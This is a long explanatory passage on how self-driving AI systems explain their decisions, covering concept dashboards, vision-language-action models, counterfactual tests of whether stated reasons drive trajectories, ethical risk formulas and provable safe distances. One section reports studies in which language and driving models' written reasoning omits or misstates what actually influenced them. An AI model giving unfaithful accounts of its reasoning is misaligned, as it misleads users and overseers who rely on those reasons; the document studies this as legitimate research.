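For the 2024 preprint, Kenny and colleagues recruited 120 people online and showed them simulations of the three situations from the track. One group saw the CW-Net explanation, and the control group saw a generic one so that both groups had about the same amount to take in. Everyone then rated how much they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken belief, for example that the car had stopped because of the cone. The average rating was 3.37 with the CW-Net explanation and 5.46 with the generic one. This difference is large, about 1.6 times the typical spread of the ratings within a group.

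The study shows that people believed the explanations, but not that they would have rejected false ones. Someone who reads "approaching stopped vehicle" next to a video of a car stopping at a cone will become less sure that the car stopped for the cone, and would probably do so even if there were no such vehicle. How strongly a person agrees with one mistaken belief is also weak evidence of whether they can predict what the car will do next.

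The studies in the *Nature* paper tested whether seeing the concepts helped people predict the car's behaviour. According to The Rundown, one study involved nine experts from Motional and 30 non-experts. Another analysed the answers of 99 participants, after excluding those who failed attention checks, and compared the concept display with a display of speed and steering information. This was a demanding comparison because speed and steering also help people guess what a car is about to do. The researchers reported that people made better predictions with the concepts, including when something surprising happened.

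These participants watched recordings of real traffic in Las Vegas. The Rundown reports that a person was driving the car when it made the recordings for the 99-person study, though Tomov's article could give the impression that CW-Net had been driving on public roads there. The study can therefore show that concepts help people follow a scene and anticipate what comes next, but not how the planner would have handled those streets or whether its explanations would have stayed useful once its own mistakes began to change the traffic around it.

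The track tests have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. CW-Net ran in a moving car and produced explanations in real time. The closed course also let the researchers run tests that would be impossible in traffic, such as repeating a drive without the cone or repeatedly approaching a cyclist with a planner that would have hit him. But they chose the three situations because the explanations had proved helpful in them, so the results don't show how often a display would help or mislead. They also made no comparison drive without the display. The driver who became more careful around the cyclist might have done so partly because a researcher in the car was taking an interest in the concept readings.

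It is also unknown whether such explanations prevent crashes. The Rundown notes this and adds that the researchers' own project page describes CW-Net as a proof of concept, tested in few scenarios and with only one type of planner. The page also says that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities, and that a display for everyday use would have to avoid distracting them. At 10 metres per second, a driver who spends two seconds reading a dashboard travels 20 metres, more than the distance to the cyclist between the vans. In the cyclist tests on the track, the driver used the display more slowly, noticing over several runs that the reading never rose and then starting the next run at a lower speed.

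## Driving models that state their reasons in words

CW-Net can only report concepts that its developers put on a list. If a mattress falls off a lorry ahead, the closest entry on the dashboard may be "approaching stopped vehicle". Vision-language-action models (VLAs) produce sentences, which could name the mattress and wouldn't require passengers to interpret percentages. These models take camera images, usually with a text instruction and a record of the car's recent motion, and output both text and a trajectory. Tests from 2026 suggest that the text often has only a small effect on the trajectory, so even a convincing sentence may not explain why the model chose that trajectory.

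### From camera images to a sentence and a path

The chip company Nvidia described one such model in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). If it were driving towards the cyclist between the parked vans, it would work roughly like this:

1. The model converts the images from two front cameras and the car's recent motion into tokens, the units a language model works with.
2. A vision-language model called Cosmos-Reason writes a short text, such as "Stop for the cyclist entering the lane from between the parked vans".
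3. A separate decoder starts from random numbers and refines them in a few steps into 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature, one pair for each tenth of a second.
4. A formula for the car's motion turns these pairs into waypoints.

In Nvidia's timing test, this took 99 milliseconds, 70 of which were spent writing 40 tokens of text. A version without text took 29 milliseconds.

The third step matters most for explanation. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes the decoder as having access to everything the vision-language model has stored about the images, motion history, instruction and text. The trajectory can therefore depend on the cyclist's pixels without depending on the word "cyclist". CW-Net's planner has to base its choice on its concept scores, whereas Alpamayo's decoder can produce a trajectory without using the words.

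### Reasons from people who weren't driving

Nvidia calls the sentences a Chain of Causation. It found the reasons in earlier datasets vague ("be cautious") or irrelevant (sunny weather). Some even referred to later events, because the labellers had watched the whole video. Its own labelling procedure has four steps:

1. Software selects clips in which the car reacts to something or prepares a manoeuvre, and someone marks the key moment, typically half a second before the reaction begins.
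2. A labeller watches only the two seconds before that moment and lists whatever could affect the decision, such as a cyclist's position and movement.
3. The labeller then watches the next six seconds and chooses what the driver did from a fixed list of seven decisions about speed and eight about steering.
4. Finally, the labeller writes a reason for the decision, using only causes from the second step, plus the route or traffic rules where they matter.

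Labellers choose each decision from a fixed list, but they can name any cause, such as "mattress". People label roughly a tenth of the 700,000 video segments, and AI models such as GPT-5 label the rest in a similar way. Nvidia reports that structured labels scored more than twice as high as free commentary for correct cause and effect. GPT-5 also did the scoring, although its judgements agreed with human ones 92% of the time.

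These reasons are still labellers' guesses about why another driver acted. If the driver slowed down because of a van's brake lights but the labeller noticed a cyclist, the label will mention the cyclist. A model trained on such labels learns which reasons an observer would find convincing in a given scene. It doesn't learn to report what its own network reacted to, because nobody could supply labels for that.

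### Training the words and the path to agree

In fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the labelled reason and then the recorded trajectory, which Nvidia writes as 128 additional tokens. Because the trajectory comes after the reason, the model can use the reason to predict it. But it can also use the images, and Nvidia acknowledges that the stated reason may then contradict the trajectory.

Nvidia therefore added reinforcement learning with three rewards. For the first, another AI model scores the generated reason from 0 to 5 against the labelled one. The second checks that the reason is consistent with the path. Software classifies the path, for example as gentle braking while going straight, and gives a reward of 1 if the text matches it in both speed and steering, and 0 otherwise. The third penalises collisions, jerky motion and distance from the recorded path.

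The model generates several outputs for each scene, and training favours those with above-average rewards. Suppose four outputs all say "stop for the cyclist", but only three give a braking path, while the fourth gives a path that keeps going. If the consistency reward is 1 when the sentence and path match and 0 when they don't, the average is 0.75. The first three outputs are then 0.25 above average and the fourth is 0.75 below it.

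Nvidia tested the rewards on a small version of the model with half a billion parameters:

| Training | Score for the reason (0–5) | Agreement of text and path | Average path error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| With reward for the reason | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| With consistency reward added | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| With safety reward added | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

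The second row shows the risk of judging explanations by how good they sound. The scores for the reasons rose by almost half, while the reasons' agreement with the path got worse. The scoring model had compared each reason with the label and did not use the path.

The consistency reward fixed this, but the score of 0.85 was calculated with the same kind of rule that the model was trained to satisfy. The score also measures only whether the stated reasons match the driving, not whether they cause it. A commentator watching the same road can often describe what a driver is about to do without influencing the driver.

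### Whether the reasons improve the driving

On difficult recordings, a small Alpamayo-R1 model came within 0.868 metres of the recorded path on average, compared with 0.994 metres for a version trained without text. Each model made six attempts per scene, and only the closest counted. A third version, which wrote only brief action labels such as "gentle decelerate", averaged 0.928 metres. About half of the improvement therefore came from naming the action, without giving a reason for it.

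Nvidia also ran the model in 75 difficult simulated scenes. The model left the drivable area in 11% of them instead of 17%. Close encounters fell from 4% to 3%, but this could easily be chance, since the margins are two to three percentage points. The distance driven between events that were the car's own fault hardly changed. Nvidia also used the model to drive a test car through city traffic and reports that nobody had to intervene, but it doesn't say how far the car drove.

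Even a clear improvement in driving wouldn't prove that the car uses its sentences while driving. Learning to write about cyclists may help the network recognise them, and the car would then drive better even if the decoder didn't use the text.

*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) found signs that a driving model's plans can be independent of its stated reasoning. When the researchers removed the reasoning from a model's training, its planning scores changed little, but the scores fell sharply when they removed information about the car's motion and route. The researchers suggest that the reasoning is a by-product of training and doesn't help to cause the plan. However, the comparison is between models trained differently, so it can't show whether a particular model relies on its own words.

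### Editing the stated reason

Researchers can test whether the model's stated reason affects its trajectory by replacing the sentence while keeping the images the same. This is the same kind of intervention as setting a network's internal units by hand, but the change is in words that anyone can read.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, did this with four models. A decoder may react slightly to any new wording, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase:

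Δ = D(edited, original) − D(paraphrased, original)

D is the average distance between matching waypoints on two paths. If paraphrasing the cyclist sentence shifts the path by 0.1 metres, and replacing it with one that means the road is clear shifts the path by 0.7 metres, then the change of meaning accounts for 0.6 metres.

The table shows the average effects in metres, with the effect of blanking the cameras included for scale. The ORION results come from a different set of recordings.

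| Change | AutoVLA | ORION | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason deleted | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Reason replaced by meaningless tokens | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Decision taken from another scene | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Decision rewritten as a different one | 0.26 | −0.02 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Decision negated | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Cameras blanked | 2.58 | 2.41 | 3.24 | 3.28 |

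AutoVLA and ORION respond mostly to whether a normal text is present and much less to its meaning, so a passenger who reads their reasons learns little about what produced the path. Alpamayo-1.5 is the only model that responds clearly to all three changes of meaning, but its largest response is only 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras.

The two Alpamayo models have the same architecture. The Alpamayo-R1 that Manalu and colleagues tested had only been fine-tuned, while Alpamayo-1.5 had also been trained with reinforcement learning. This suggests that reinforcement learning made the words matter more, although comparing two models isn't enough to be sure.

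Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, got a more extreme result for Alpamayo-1.5. For a scene in which a car accelerates through a green light, they inserted five contradictory reasons, including a red light that required immediate braking and an instruction to turn left. The model's path didn't change, even when they also hid the images and the motion history. Another driving model, OpenREAD, began to follow the inserted reasons only when they hid the images of the road.

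Manalu and colleagues' result deserves more weight because they used 349 driving events instead of one scene, and their recordings were in the format Alpamayo was built for. They also checked their procedure by giving each model its own unedited text. If a model has only the text left and still doesn't react, the text may not have reached the decoder.

### What a weak reaction means

A model that reacts weakly to false text may be driving well. If the cameras show a cyclist but the sentence reads "the road is clear", the car should brake. The deletion result for Alpamayo-1.5 is consistent with this interpretation, since the images may already contain all the information in the original sentence that mattered for the path.

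A sentence can also be faithful without affecting the driving. "Stopping for the cyclist" would be faithful if the decoder had reacted to the cyclist in the images. Researchers can test this by editing the images, but not by editing the sentence.

Manalu and colleagues therefore removed the object named in the reason, such as a stopped truck, from the camera images, along with its shadow and reflections. They then had the model write a new reason and plan a new path. They did this for 157 objects named by Alpamayo-1.5 and for similar numbers named by two other models. The new reasons consistently left out the missing object, which is good evidence that the written reasons depend on the images.

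The paths didn't always match the stated reasons. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first produced text giving a truck blocking the left side of the lane as the reason for moving right. Without the truck, the text described a move to the left for a vehicle entering from the right, but the path stayed almost the same. So the truck can't have determined the path, even though the first explanation sounded sensible. Manalu and colleagues give examples of such mismatches but no overall rate.

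They do report a simpler check, how often a car whose text announces a move to the left or right ends up on that side. With AutoVLA, it did so in 187 of 202 scenes. The figures were 71 of 155 for Alpamayo-1.5 and 59 of 121 for Alpamayo-R1, both no better than chance.

AutoVLA's text matches its path very well, but the editing results show that changing the text's meaning has little effect on the path. Their agreement can therefore wrongly suggest that the text guides the driving. A likely explanation is that both follow the driving instruction. For example, if the route turns left, the text mentions a left turn and the path makes one.

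The low rates for Alpamayo probably overstate the problem. Its list of decisions includes small moves within a lane, but the test measures only where the path ends. On a road that curves gently to the right with a radius of 300 metres, a car that shifts half a metre to the left will still be about 5.5 metres to the right of its original heading after 60 metres. It may also have returned to the middle of the lane by then. A fairer test would measure the movement relative to the lane.

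Still, Nvidia's consistency score of 0.85 doesn't guarantee that a released model's words match its driving. Reinforcement learning adjusted the path that the language model outputs as tokens, but on the road a separate decoder produces the path, so some of the agreement between words and driving may be lost.

### Reasons that language models leave out

Researchers have studied the same problem for longer in language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes early experiments on Anthropic's Claude models, in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it, much as Manalu and colleagues did with driving models.

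In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) looked instead for omissions. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer when given the hint, the hint had evidently influenced it, and its written reasoning should have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

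*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even on ordinary test questions without planted hints, though less of it in models trained to reason at length.

These percentages can't be applied to cars. A language model may need its written steps to solve a hard problem, because it can't do all the work at once. Alpamayo may need its text less, because the text is only about 40 tokens long and the decoder also receives visual information about the road. That makes a weak link between words and action more likely in driving than in language models.

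Driving models can fail in the same way. A car might brake partly because of a van's brake lights, while the model's sentence mentions only the cyclist. Removing the objects named in the sentence would not reveal the influence of the brake lights. An equivalent of the Anthropic study would add lit brake lights to recordings, select the scenes in which the path changed, and count how often the new sentence mentioned the lights.

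In an experiment described in *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026), researchers corrupted the written reasoning of a robot-control model. The robot's actions were sensitive to which objects the text mentioned, but not to the order of the steps or to words about position. If driving models behave similarly, the word "cyclist" in a model's reasoning could influence the car's path while "from the right, so brake" had no effect.

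### Explainers that answer questions

A passenger may want to ask about something the car's explanation didn't cover, such as whether the car would have stopped for a dog. Chembu and colleagues tested ten driving models and three general vision-language models on 7,285 questions about cause and effect in traffic scenes. In a scene with a green light, a pedestrian on the pavement and a parked car, for example, a model should identify the light as the reason to keep going, the pedestrian as relevant if they step into the road, and the parked car as irrelevant.

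The best model, a general-purpose one, answered 71% of the questions correctly, compared with 46% for guessing. Alpamayo-1.5 scored 37%, though this may be partly because answers in a format the software couldn't read counted as wrong. Across the 13 models, the quality of the answers was practically unrelated to the accuracy of the planned paths. A car that drives well may therefore explain its driving badly, or the reverse.

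Other explainers are separate from the driving system. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) examines what explanations can contribute to safety, partly by putting misleading questions to a driving explainer. Such a question might be "Why is the car turning left?" when the car is going straight on. An explainer that corrects the mistake has at least compared the question with the scene. If it instead invents an obstacle on the right, it is explaining a turn that isn't happening, and its answers to ordinary questions deserve less trust too.

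This matters for passengers, who often ask because they have the wrong idea of what the car is doing. But passing the test only shows that an explainer can recognise the manoeuvre. If the explainer receives the same video as the planner but nothing from inside the planner, its reasons are still guesses about the planner's decision.

A separate explainer is more reliable when the driving network has few inputs. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (Braoui, Bouali and Farhi, 2026) describes one for a simulated car that passengers can ask to drive fast, drive comfortably or stop. The driving network receives eight values, including the car's speed, the state of the traffic light and the distance to anyone crossing. One language model checks whether the car's action conflicts with the passenger's request, and another explains any conflict.

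If someone asks the car to go faster and it brakes at a red light, the explainer can find the light among the eight values the network receives. It can't determine how the network weighed those values, but a van's shadow can't have been the real reason, because none of them describes shadows. A shadow can't be ruled out this way for a camera-based network, because camera images can include shadows.

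### Who can rely on the words

Passengers have the most to gain from explanations in words. They can understand "cyclist ahead, stopping" in a second, then look up and check that there is a cyclist and that the car is stopping. But they can't check whether the car is stopping because of the cyclist, and the editing tests cast doubt on that kind of causal claim.

A fluent reason sounds equally certain whether it is right or wrong, so a wrong one can lead passengers to trust the car more than they should. CW-Net's safety driver had a low cyclist reading as a warning. Alpamayo-R1 writes a reason for every scene, but a passenger who reads "stopping for the cyclist" sees no such number.

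Engineers can make some use of the text even if it is unfaithful. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes monitoring whether the text and trajectory agree while the car drives, since a contradiction means at least one of them is wrong. An alarm for contradictions is useful only if they are rare, but with the simple left-or-right check, it would have gone off in 84 of Alpamayo-1.5's 155 scenes.

For a crash investigator, the stored sentence would be a lead to check by editing and replaying the recording.

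## Principles written as formulas in the planner

A driving model can state a reason and then plan a trajectory that doesn't follow it. Engineers can give a principle more control over the car by writing it as a formula that the planner has to calculate before the car acts. The formula can be a goal, such as spreading risk fairly, or a limit, such as a minimum distance to the car ahead. People can then read, debate and change the principle without understanding the networks around it. However, those networks supply the numbers in the formula, and someone has to decide how much risk to accept or how much distance to require.

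### From the trolley problem to the ethics of risk

*Autonomous Driving Ethics* (Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the Technical University of Munich (TUM), argues that real driving differs from the trolley problem, a common starting point for debates about the ethics of self-driving cars, because a car can choose from a continuous range of trajectories and the outcome of each is uncertain. In the trolley thought experiment, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one, so there are only two options and both outcomes are certain.

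One example is a car driving between a truck and a cyclist. Keeping further from the truck makes the car's passengers safer but puts the cyclist in more danger, and keeping further from the cyclist does the reverse. The car's position in the lane therefore affects how much risk each person bears, although the car isn't choosing who dies.

Every planner distributes risk in this way, even if nobody intended it to. A network trained on recorded driving will tend to keep the distances that human drivers kept. Geisslinger and colleagues cite the objection that watching people teaches a car what is common rather than what is ethical. A manufacturer might also favour its customers. In 2014, Google described in a patent how a car could position itself in its lane to minimise its own exposure to risk.

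The Munich group therefore based its planner on the ethics of risk, the study of what people ought to do when they aren't certain of the consequences.

### How the Munich planner works

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, turned this idea into software. When *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the final version, TUM (2023) presented it as the first ethical algorithm to distribute risk fairly instead of making either/or choices. Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, his doctoral thesis, gives more detail and further tests. The planner repeats four steps ten times a second:

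1. It generates many candidate trajectories for the next two seconds and calculates the risk that each one poses to every detected road user.
2. It sorts the candidates into four groups: physically impossible, certain to collide if everyone moves as planned, above a ceiling on risk, and valid.
3. It calculates a cost for each candidate in the best group that isn't empty. For valid trajectories, the cost combines risk, comfort and progress towards the destination. If there are no valid ones, only risk counts.
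4. It chooses the candidate with the lowest cost.

Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do:

R = p × H

The probability p comes from a neural network that predicts where each road user will go and how uncertain that prediction is. The harm H runs from 0 to 1 and stands for the probability of a serious injury. It depends mainly on how abruptly the collision would change a person's speed. For road user A in a collision with B, with masses m, speeds v and an angle α between their directions, the change is

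Δv = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α).

Suppose a 1,500 kg car at 10 m/s hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle and is crossing its path at 5 m/s. The cyclist's speed changes by about 10.5 m/s and the car's by only 0.6 m/s. A second formula turns this change into harm:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

The researchers fitted the constants c to US crash records, separately for people who are enclosed in a vehicle and people who are not. The term c_area accounts for which part of a vehicle takes the impact. Property damage doesn't count, in keeping with the German rule that life comes first, and neither does a person's age or gender.

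Because p and H change along a trajectory, the planner uses the highest value that their product reaches at any moment.

### Two paths past a cyclist

A simplified example shows why the Munich group combined several principles. A car can pass a cyclist closely (path A) or swing out towards the oncoming lane (path B). The risks are made up:

| Person | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 0.004 | 0.002 |
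| Passenger | 0.0005 | 0.0015 |
| Oncoming driver | 0.0005 | 0.002 |
| Total | 0.005 | 0.0055 |

Under the principle of least total risk, which the researchers call the Bayes principle, the planner picks path A. Under equal treatment it picks path B, because the differences in risk between the three pairs of people add up to 0.007 on A and only 0.001 on B. Under priority for the worst-off it also picks B, since the largest individual risk is 0.002 there and 0.004 on A. A ceiling of 0.003 per person rules A out before the planner compares the paths, because the cyclist's risk exceeds it.

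Each of these principles can give absurd results when used alone. Geisslinger and colleagues point out that a planner following only equal treatment would choose the certain death of two people over a 1% chance of a slight injury to one of them. A planner following only priority for the worst-off, in the form they use, would choose near-maximum harm to any number of people to spare one person a 1% chance of slightly greater harm. Least total risk can put nearly all the risk on one person.

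The planner therefore adds up weighted costs:

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

J_B is the average risk per person and J_E the average difference between two people's risks. J_M stands for the worst-off and J_R for responsibility, and the weights w determine how much each principle counts. Without J_M and J_R, the planner would choose path A only if w_B were more than 12 times w_E.

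The term for the worst-off measures the greatest possible harm, regardless of how likely it is. In the example, hitting the cyclist might cause a harm of 0.4 on either path, with a probability of 1% on path A and 0.5% on path B. A collision with the oncoming car might have a probability of 0.2% on path A and cause a harm of 0.25 to each driver or passenger. On path B, it might have a probability of 0.4% and cause a harm of 0.375 to the passenger and 0.5 to the oncoming driver. These numbers give exactly the risks in the table, but the greatest harm is 0.4 on path A and 0.5 on path B, so the planner's version of the principle favours path A. People who agree to put the worst-off first could still disagree about whether that means the person in most danger or the person who might suffer the worst injury.

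Responsibility is the most controversial of the principles. The planner works out the area each road user can reach without breaking traffic rules. If a collision could happen only outside that area, the planner assigns the road user part of the responsibility and gives their risk less weight in the total. Halving the weight of the cyclist's risk would lower the total to 0.003 on path A and 0.0045 on path B, which would favor passing closely even more. The discount never reaches 100%, and motor vehicles always carry a small share of responsibility because of their mass. Geisslinger and colleagues concede that the planner can't distinguish a careless pedestrian from one running for their life.

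In the 2021 paper, the researchers claim that the design's decisions can be explained by naming the principle that dominated them. This works in the example, where a planner using only the first two terms with equal weights would choose path B because its more even distribution of risk outweighed its slightly higher total. An engineer could check this by setting w_E to zero and seeing the choice change to A. The explanation would be faithful, but it would take the risks as given and leave out how the network arrived at a 1% chance of hitting the cyclist.

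### Results in 2,000 simulated scenarios

The Munich group tested the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some taken from recordings and others built to be dangerous. The table shows Geisslinger's figures for the total harm from all collisions, where 1 is the greatest possible harm to one road user. The standard planner ignores risk, the selfish planner minimises only the risk to its own vehicle, and the combined planner uses three principles with weights from a survey.

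| Planner | Own car | All other road users | Of these, unprotected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Combined | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Least total risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equal treatment only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

The largest improvement came from considering risk at all. Even the selfish planner almost halved the total harm, probably because a car that avoids collisions to reduce its own risk also avoids harming the people it would have hit.

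The choice of principle mattered more for who got hurt. Compared with the selfish planner, the combined one reduced harm to unprotected people, such as pedestrians and cyclists, by more than half, but harm to its own car rose by 0.51 and harm to people in other vehicles by 1.07. The designers wanted this kind of shift, although they describe it mainly as a shift of harm towards their own car.

The case for combining principles is weaker. Minimizing total risk alone did slightly better overall than the combination, and almost as well for unprotected people. Putting the worst-off first did hardly better than ignoring risk, which is unsurprising because that principle leaves out probability.

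These differences come from a small number of accidents. The simulated road users followed fixed paths whatever the car did, and would even drive into the back of it if it slowed down. The tests therefore left out the responsibility principle, which depends on how people react to one another. The planner has not driven a real car in any of this work. The prototype takes about 2.7 milliseconds per candidate on a laptop, or 675 milliseconds for 250 candidates, but it has to choose every 100 milliseconds. Geisslinger expects calculating the candidates in parallel to be considerably faster.

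Geisslinger also tested the ceiling on risk. In one scenario, the car was behind a slow scooter on a country road with heavy oncoming traffic. It overtook when there was no ceiling but stayed behind the scooter when the ceiling was one in ten million, although the software contained no rule about overtaking. This worked when the car planned two seconds ahead, but with only one second it couldn't properly assess the danger.

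### A distance that is safe by proof

A limit on risk still depends on estimated probabilities. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules from the driving-technology company Mobileye, avoids them by assuming the worst behaviour that a driver can reasonably expect from others. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents RSS as a mathematical version of the legal duty to take reasonable care.

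Mobileye argues that test driving can't prove a car safe enough. Human drivers in the US cause about one fatal accident per million hours of driving. To show that a car is a thousand times safer, a company would have to drive about 30 billion miles, or 150 times the 200 million that Waymo reported in 2026. It would then have to start again after every change to the planning software. Mobileye instead proposes proving that the car follows certain rules, whatever software chooses its trajectories.

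The simplest rule is not to hit anyone from behind. The rear car has to keep a distance of at least

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B).

If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, and a is its maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most B.

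Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The response time is 0.5 seconds, and the rear car accelerates at up to 2 m/s² before braking at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at up to 8 m/s². The calculation has four parts:

- During the response time, the rear car covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 metres at its current speed.
- Accelerating adds ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 0.25 metres and brings it to 21 m/s.
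- Braking from 21 m/s takes 21² / (2 × 4) = 55.1 metres.
- The front car travels 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres before it stops.

The safe distance is therefore 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 metres, which the car covers in two seconds.

When the gap becomes too small, RSS also requires the rear car to brake at 4 m/s² or more after the response time, until the distance is safe again. If the car is standing still, it must not set off. The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions starts from the fact that the gap must become unsafe before any collision. At that moment, it is still just long enough for the required braking to work, so the rear car either restores a safe gap or stops in time. The same argument applies each time the gap becomes unsafe again. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a program that checks mathematical proofs to confirm the result for movement along the lane, and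 carried the guarantee over to computer code.

A car surrounded by others can apply the rule to each of them separately and obey the strictest result. RSS also has rules about cutting in, right of way and places with limited visibility. The visibility rule matters for the cyclist between the parked vans because it requires the car to be careful before the cyclist appears.

RSS is meant to ensure that the car never causes a crash. The car can still be in one, because a car in the middle lane of a motorway can't stop those beside it from swerving into it. Geisslinger cites early findings that such an approach could lead cars to put avoiding blame before avoiding accidents. Mobileye's fifth rule partly answers this objection by requiring the car to prevent an accident whenever it can do so without causing another.

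### Checks around learned planners

A rule like this can govern a planner that nobody understands. Suppose an end-to-end network proposes closing to 30 metres behind the car ahead. A separate check calculates that 40.4 metres are necessary and makes the car brake. The log can record both distances, which gives an investigator a faithful explanation of why the check intervened. The log doesn't explain why the network proposed such a short gap, and if the check never intervenes, it shows only that the rule allowed the trajectory.

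The idea is older than today's driving networks. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces it to the Simplex architecture, in which a high-performance controller does the driving and a simpler, verified controller takes over when safety is at risk. A rule-based backup of the same general kind made the robotaxi stop for a cyclist its planner had ignored.

Most published end-to-end planners still lack such a guarantee. According to the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), they offer better benchmark results rather than proofs, and practical systems will probably need something to monitor or constrain the network while it drives.

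Recent designs are meant to interfere as little as possible. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) describes a guard that checks each driving command against explicit traffic-safety rules and replaces any unsafe command with the closest safe one. The network needs no retraining, and the paper reports a 15% rise in task success. But the guard works only if the driving model exposes information about the scene, so it can't work with a network that outputs only waypoints.

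A check can also improve the driving. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) tested a filter that corrects unsafe actions from a planner that makes a car drift around bends. The filter cut the average sideways deviation from the planned path by 26%, while the typical speed error rose only from 0.46 to 0.48 m/s. Drifting is a special case, though, because a small mistake can quickly grow into a large one.

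Other researchers build safety into the planner's scoring and let training determine what counts as risky. In *READ*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) train a network to draw the risk map, because they think traditional maps have fixed shapes and weights that don't adapt to the scene. In *Beyond Waypoint Regression*, Abouelazm, Polley and colleagues (2026) say that planners that imitate human paths are hard to adapt to new safety constraints after training, so their system learns a cost for each trajectory the car could physically follow. Both teams report better driving results than the systems they compared theirs with.

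These learned scores are easier to inspect than bare waypoints, because an engineer can see which places or trajectories the network rates as dangerous. But nobody has written down the principle behind the scores. An engineer can read the Munich formula and object to it before the car drives, whereas a learned risk map has to be tested scene by scene. *SafeDrive* (2026) similarly criticizes the largely implicit reasoning of recent planners that score trajectories for collision risk, lane departure and comfort.

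### The numbers that go into the formulas

The formulas are readable, but they depend on detections and predictions from opaque networks. If the Munich planner's prediction network wrongly put the chance of hitting the cyclist at 0.7% instead of 1%, the cyclist's risk on path A would be 0.0028. The path would then fall below the ceiling of 0.003 and be allowed, and the log would show a correct calculation based on the wrong probability.

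The planner also underestimates some risks. Its probabilities cover only uncertainty about where detected road users will go, not about whether the sensors have detected everyone. The 2021 design was supposed to account for hidden areas, but the software the group tested doesn't. A cyclist behind a parked van therefore adds nothing to the calculated risk until the sensors detect them. Even for visible road users, the prediction network can assign some of the probability to places where they can't drive, which makes collisions elsewhere seem less likely than they are.

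This weakens the 2021 paper's claim that the approach involves no black box, because investigators could read the car's calculations after an accident. They could read the risk calculation, but not how the network made its prediction. Geisslinger acknowledges in the thesis that most perception software consists of networks with black-box characteristics. He also suggests that networks may give higher uncertainty estimates in unfamiliar situations, which would make the planner more careful. That would help if the estimates were reliable, but a network can also assign low uncertainty to a wrong prediction.

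RSS needs fewer inputs, but it can also fail if those inputs are wrong. If the sensors measure the front car's speed as 22 m/s when it is 20, the formula gives a minimum safe distance of 35.1 metres instead of 40.4. If they miss the front car, there is no distance to check. In Tempe, a check based on the software's wrong path predictions would probably have reacted too late as well.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that sensing is easier to validate than planning, because engineers can test it on recordings. They also propose that at least two independent systems be able to detect every object. If each missed one object in 30,000, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss about one object in a billion. But their mistakes may be related. A camera network and a lidar network could both struggle with a person pushing a bicycle if such people were rare in the training data of both.

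For the same reason, a check on an end-to-end planner is more useful if it has its own perception. If the check relies on the planner network's object list, both can fail when the network misses a cyclist.

### Who chooses the weights and limits

Even with perfect inputs, people must still choose the weights and the risk ceiling in the formulas, because mathematics can't determine them. Geisslinger and colleagues leave these choices to society and say that different countries, or even individuals, may want different values. They point out that speed limits already set a level of acceptable risk without stating it, and they think that making the number visible invites debate.

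Geisslinger tried to obtain the weights from a survey. Participants answered nine questions about how to divide risk between two other people. The average weights from 247 people were 53.5% for least total risk, 34.7% for the worst-off and 11.7% for equal treatment. Some combination of the three principles matched all nine answers for 81% of the participants, compared with 7% for random answers. This suggests that the principles describe how these people think, but most were men and most were from Germany. Their answers also varied widely, and Geisslinger notes that an average is a compromise rather than a consensus, and that a better survey would ask which settings people could accept.

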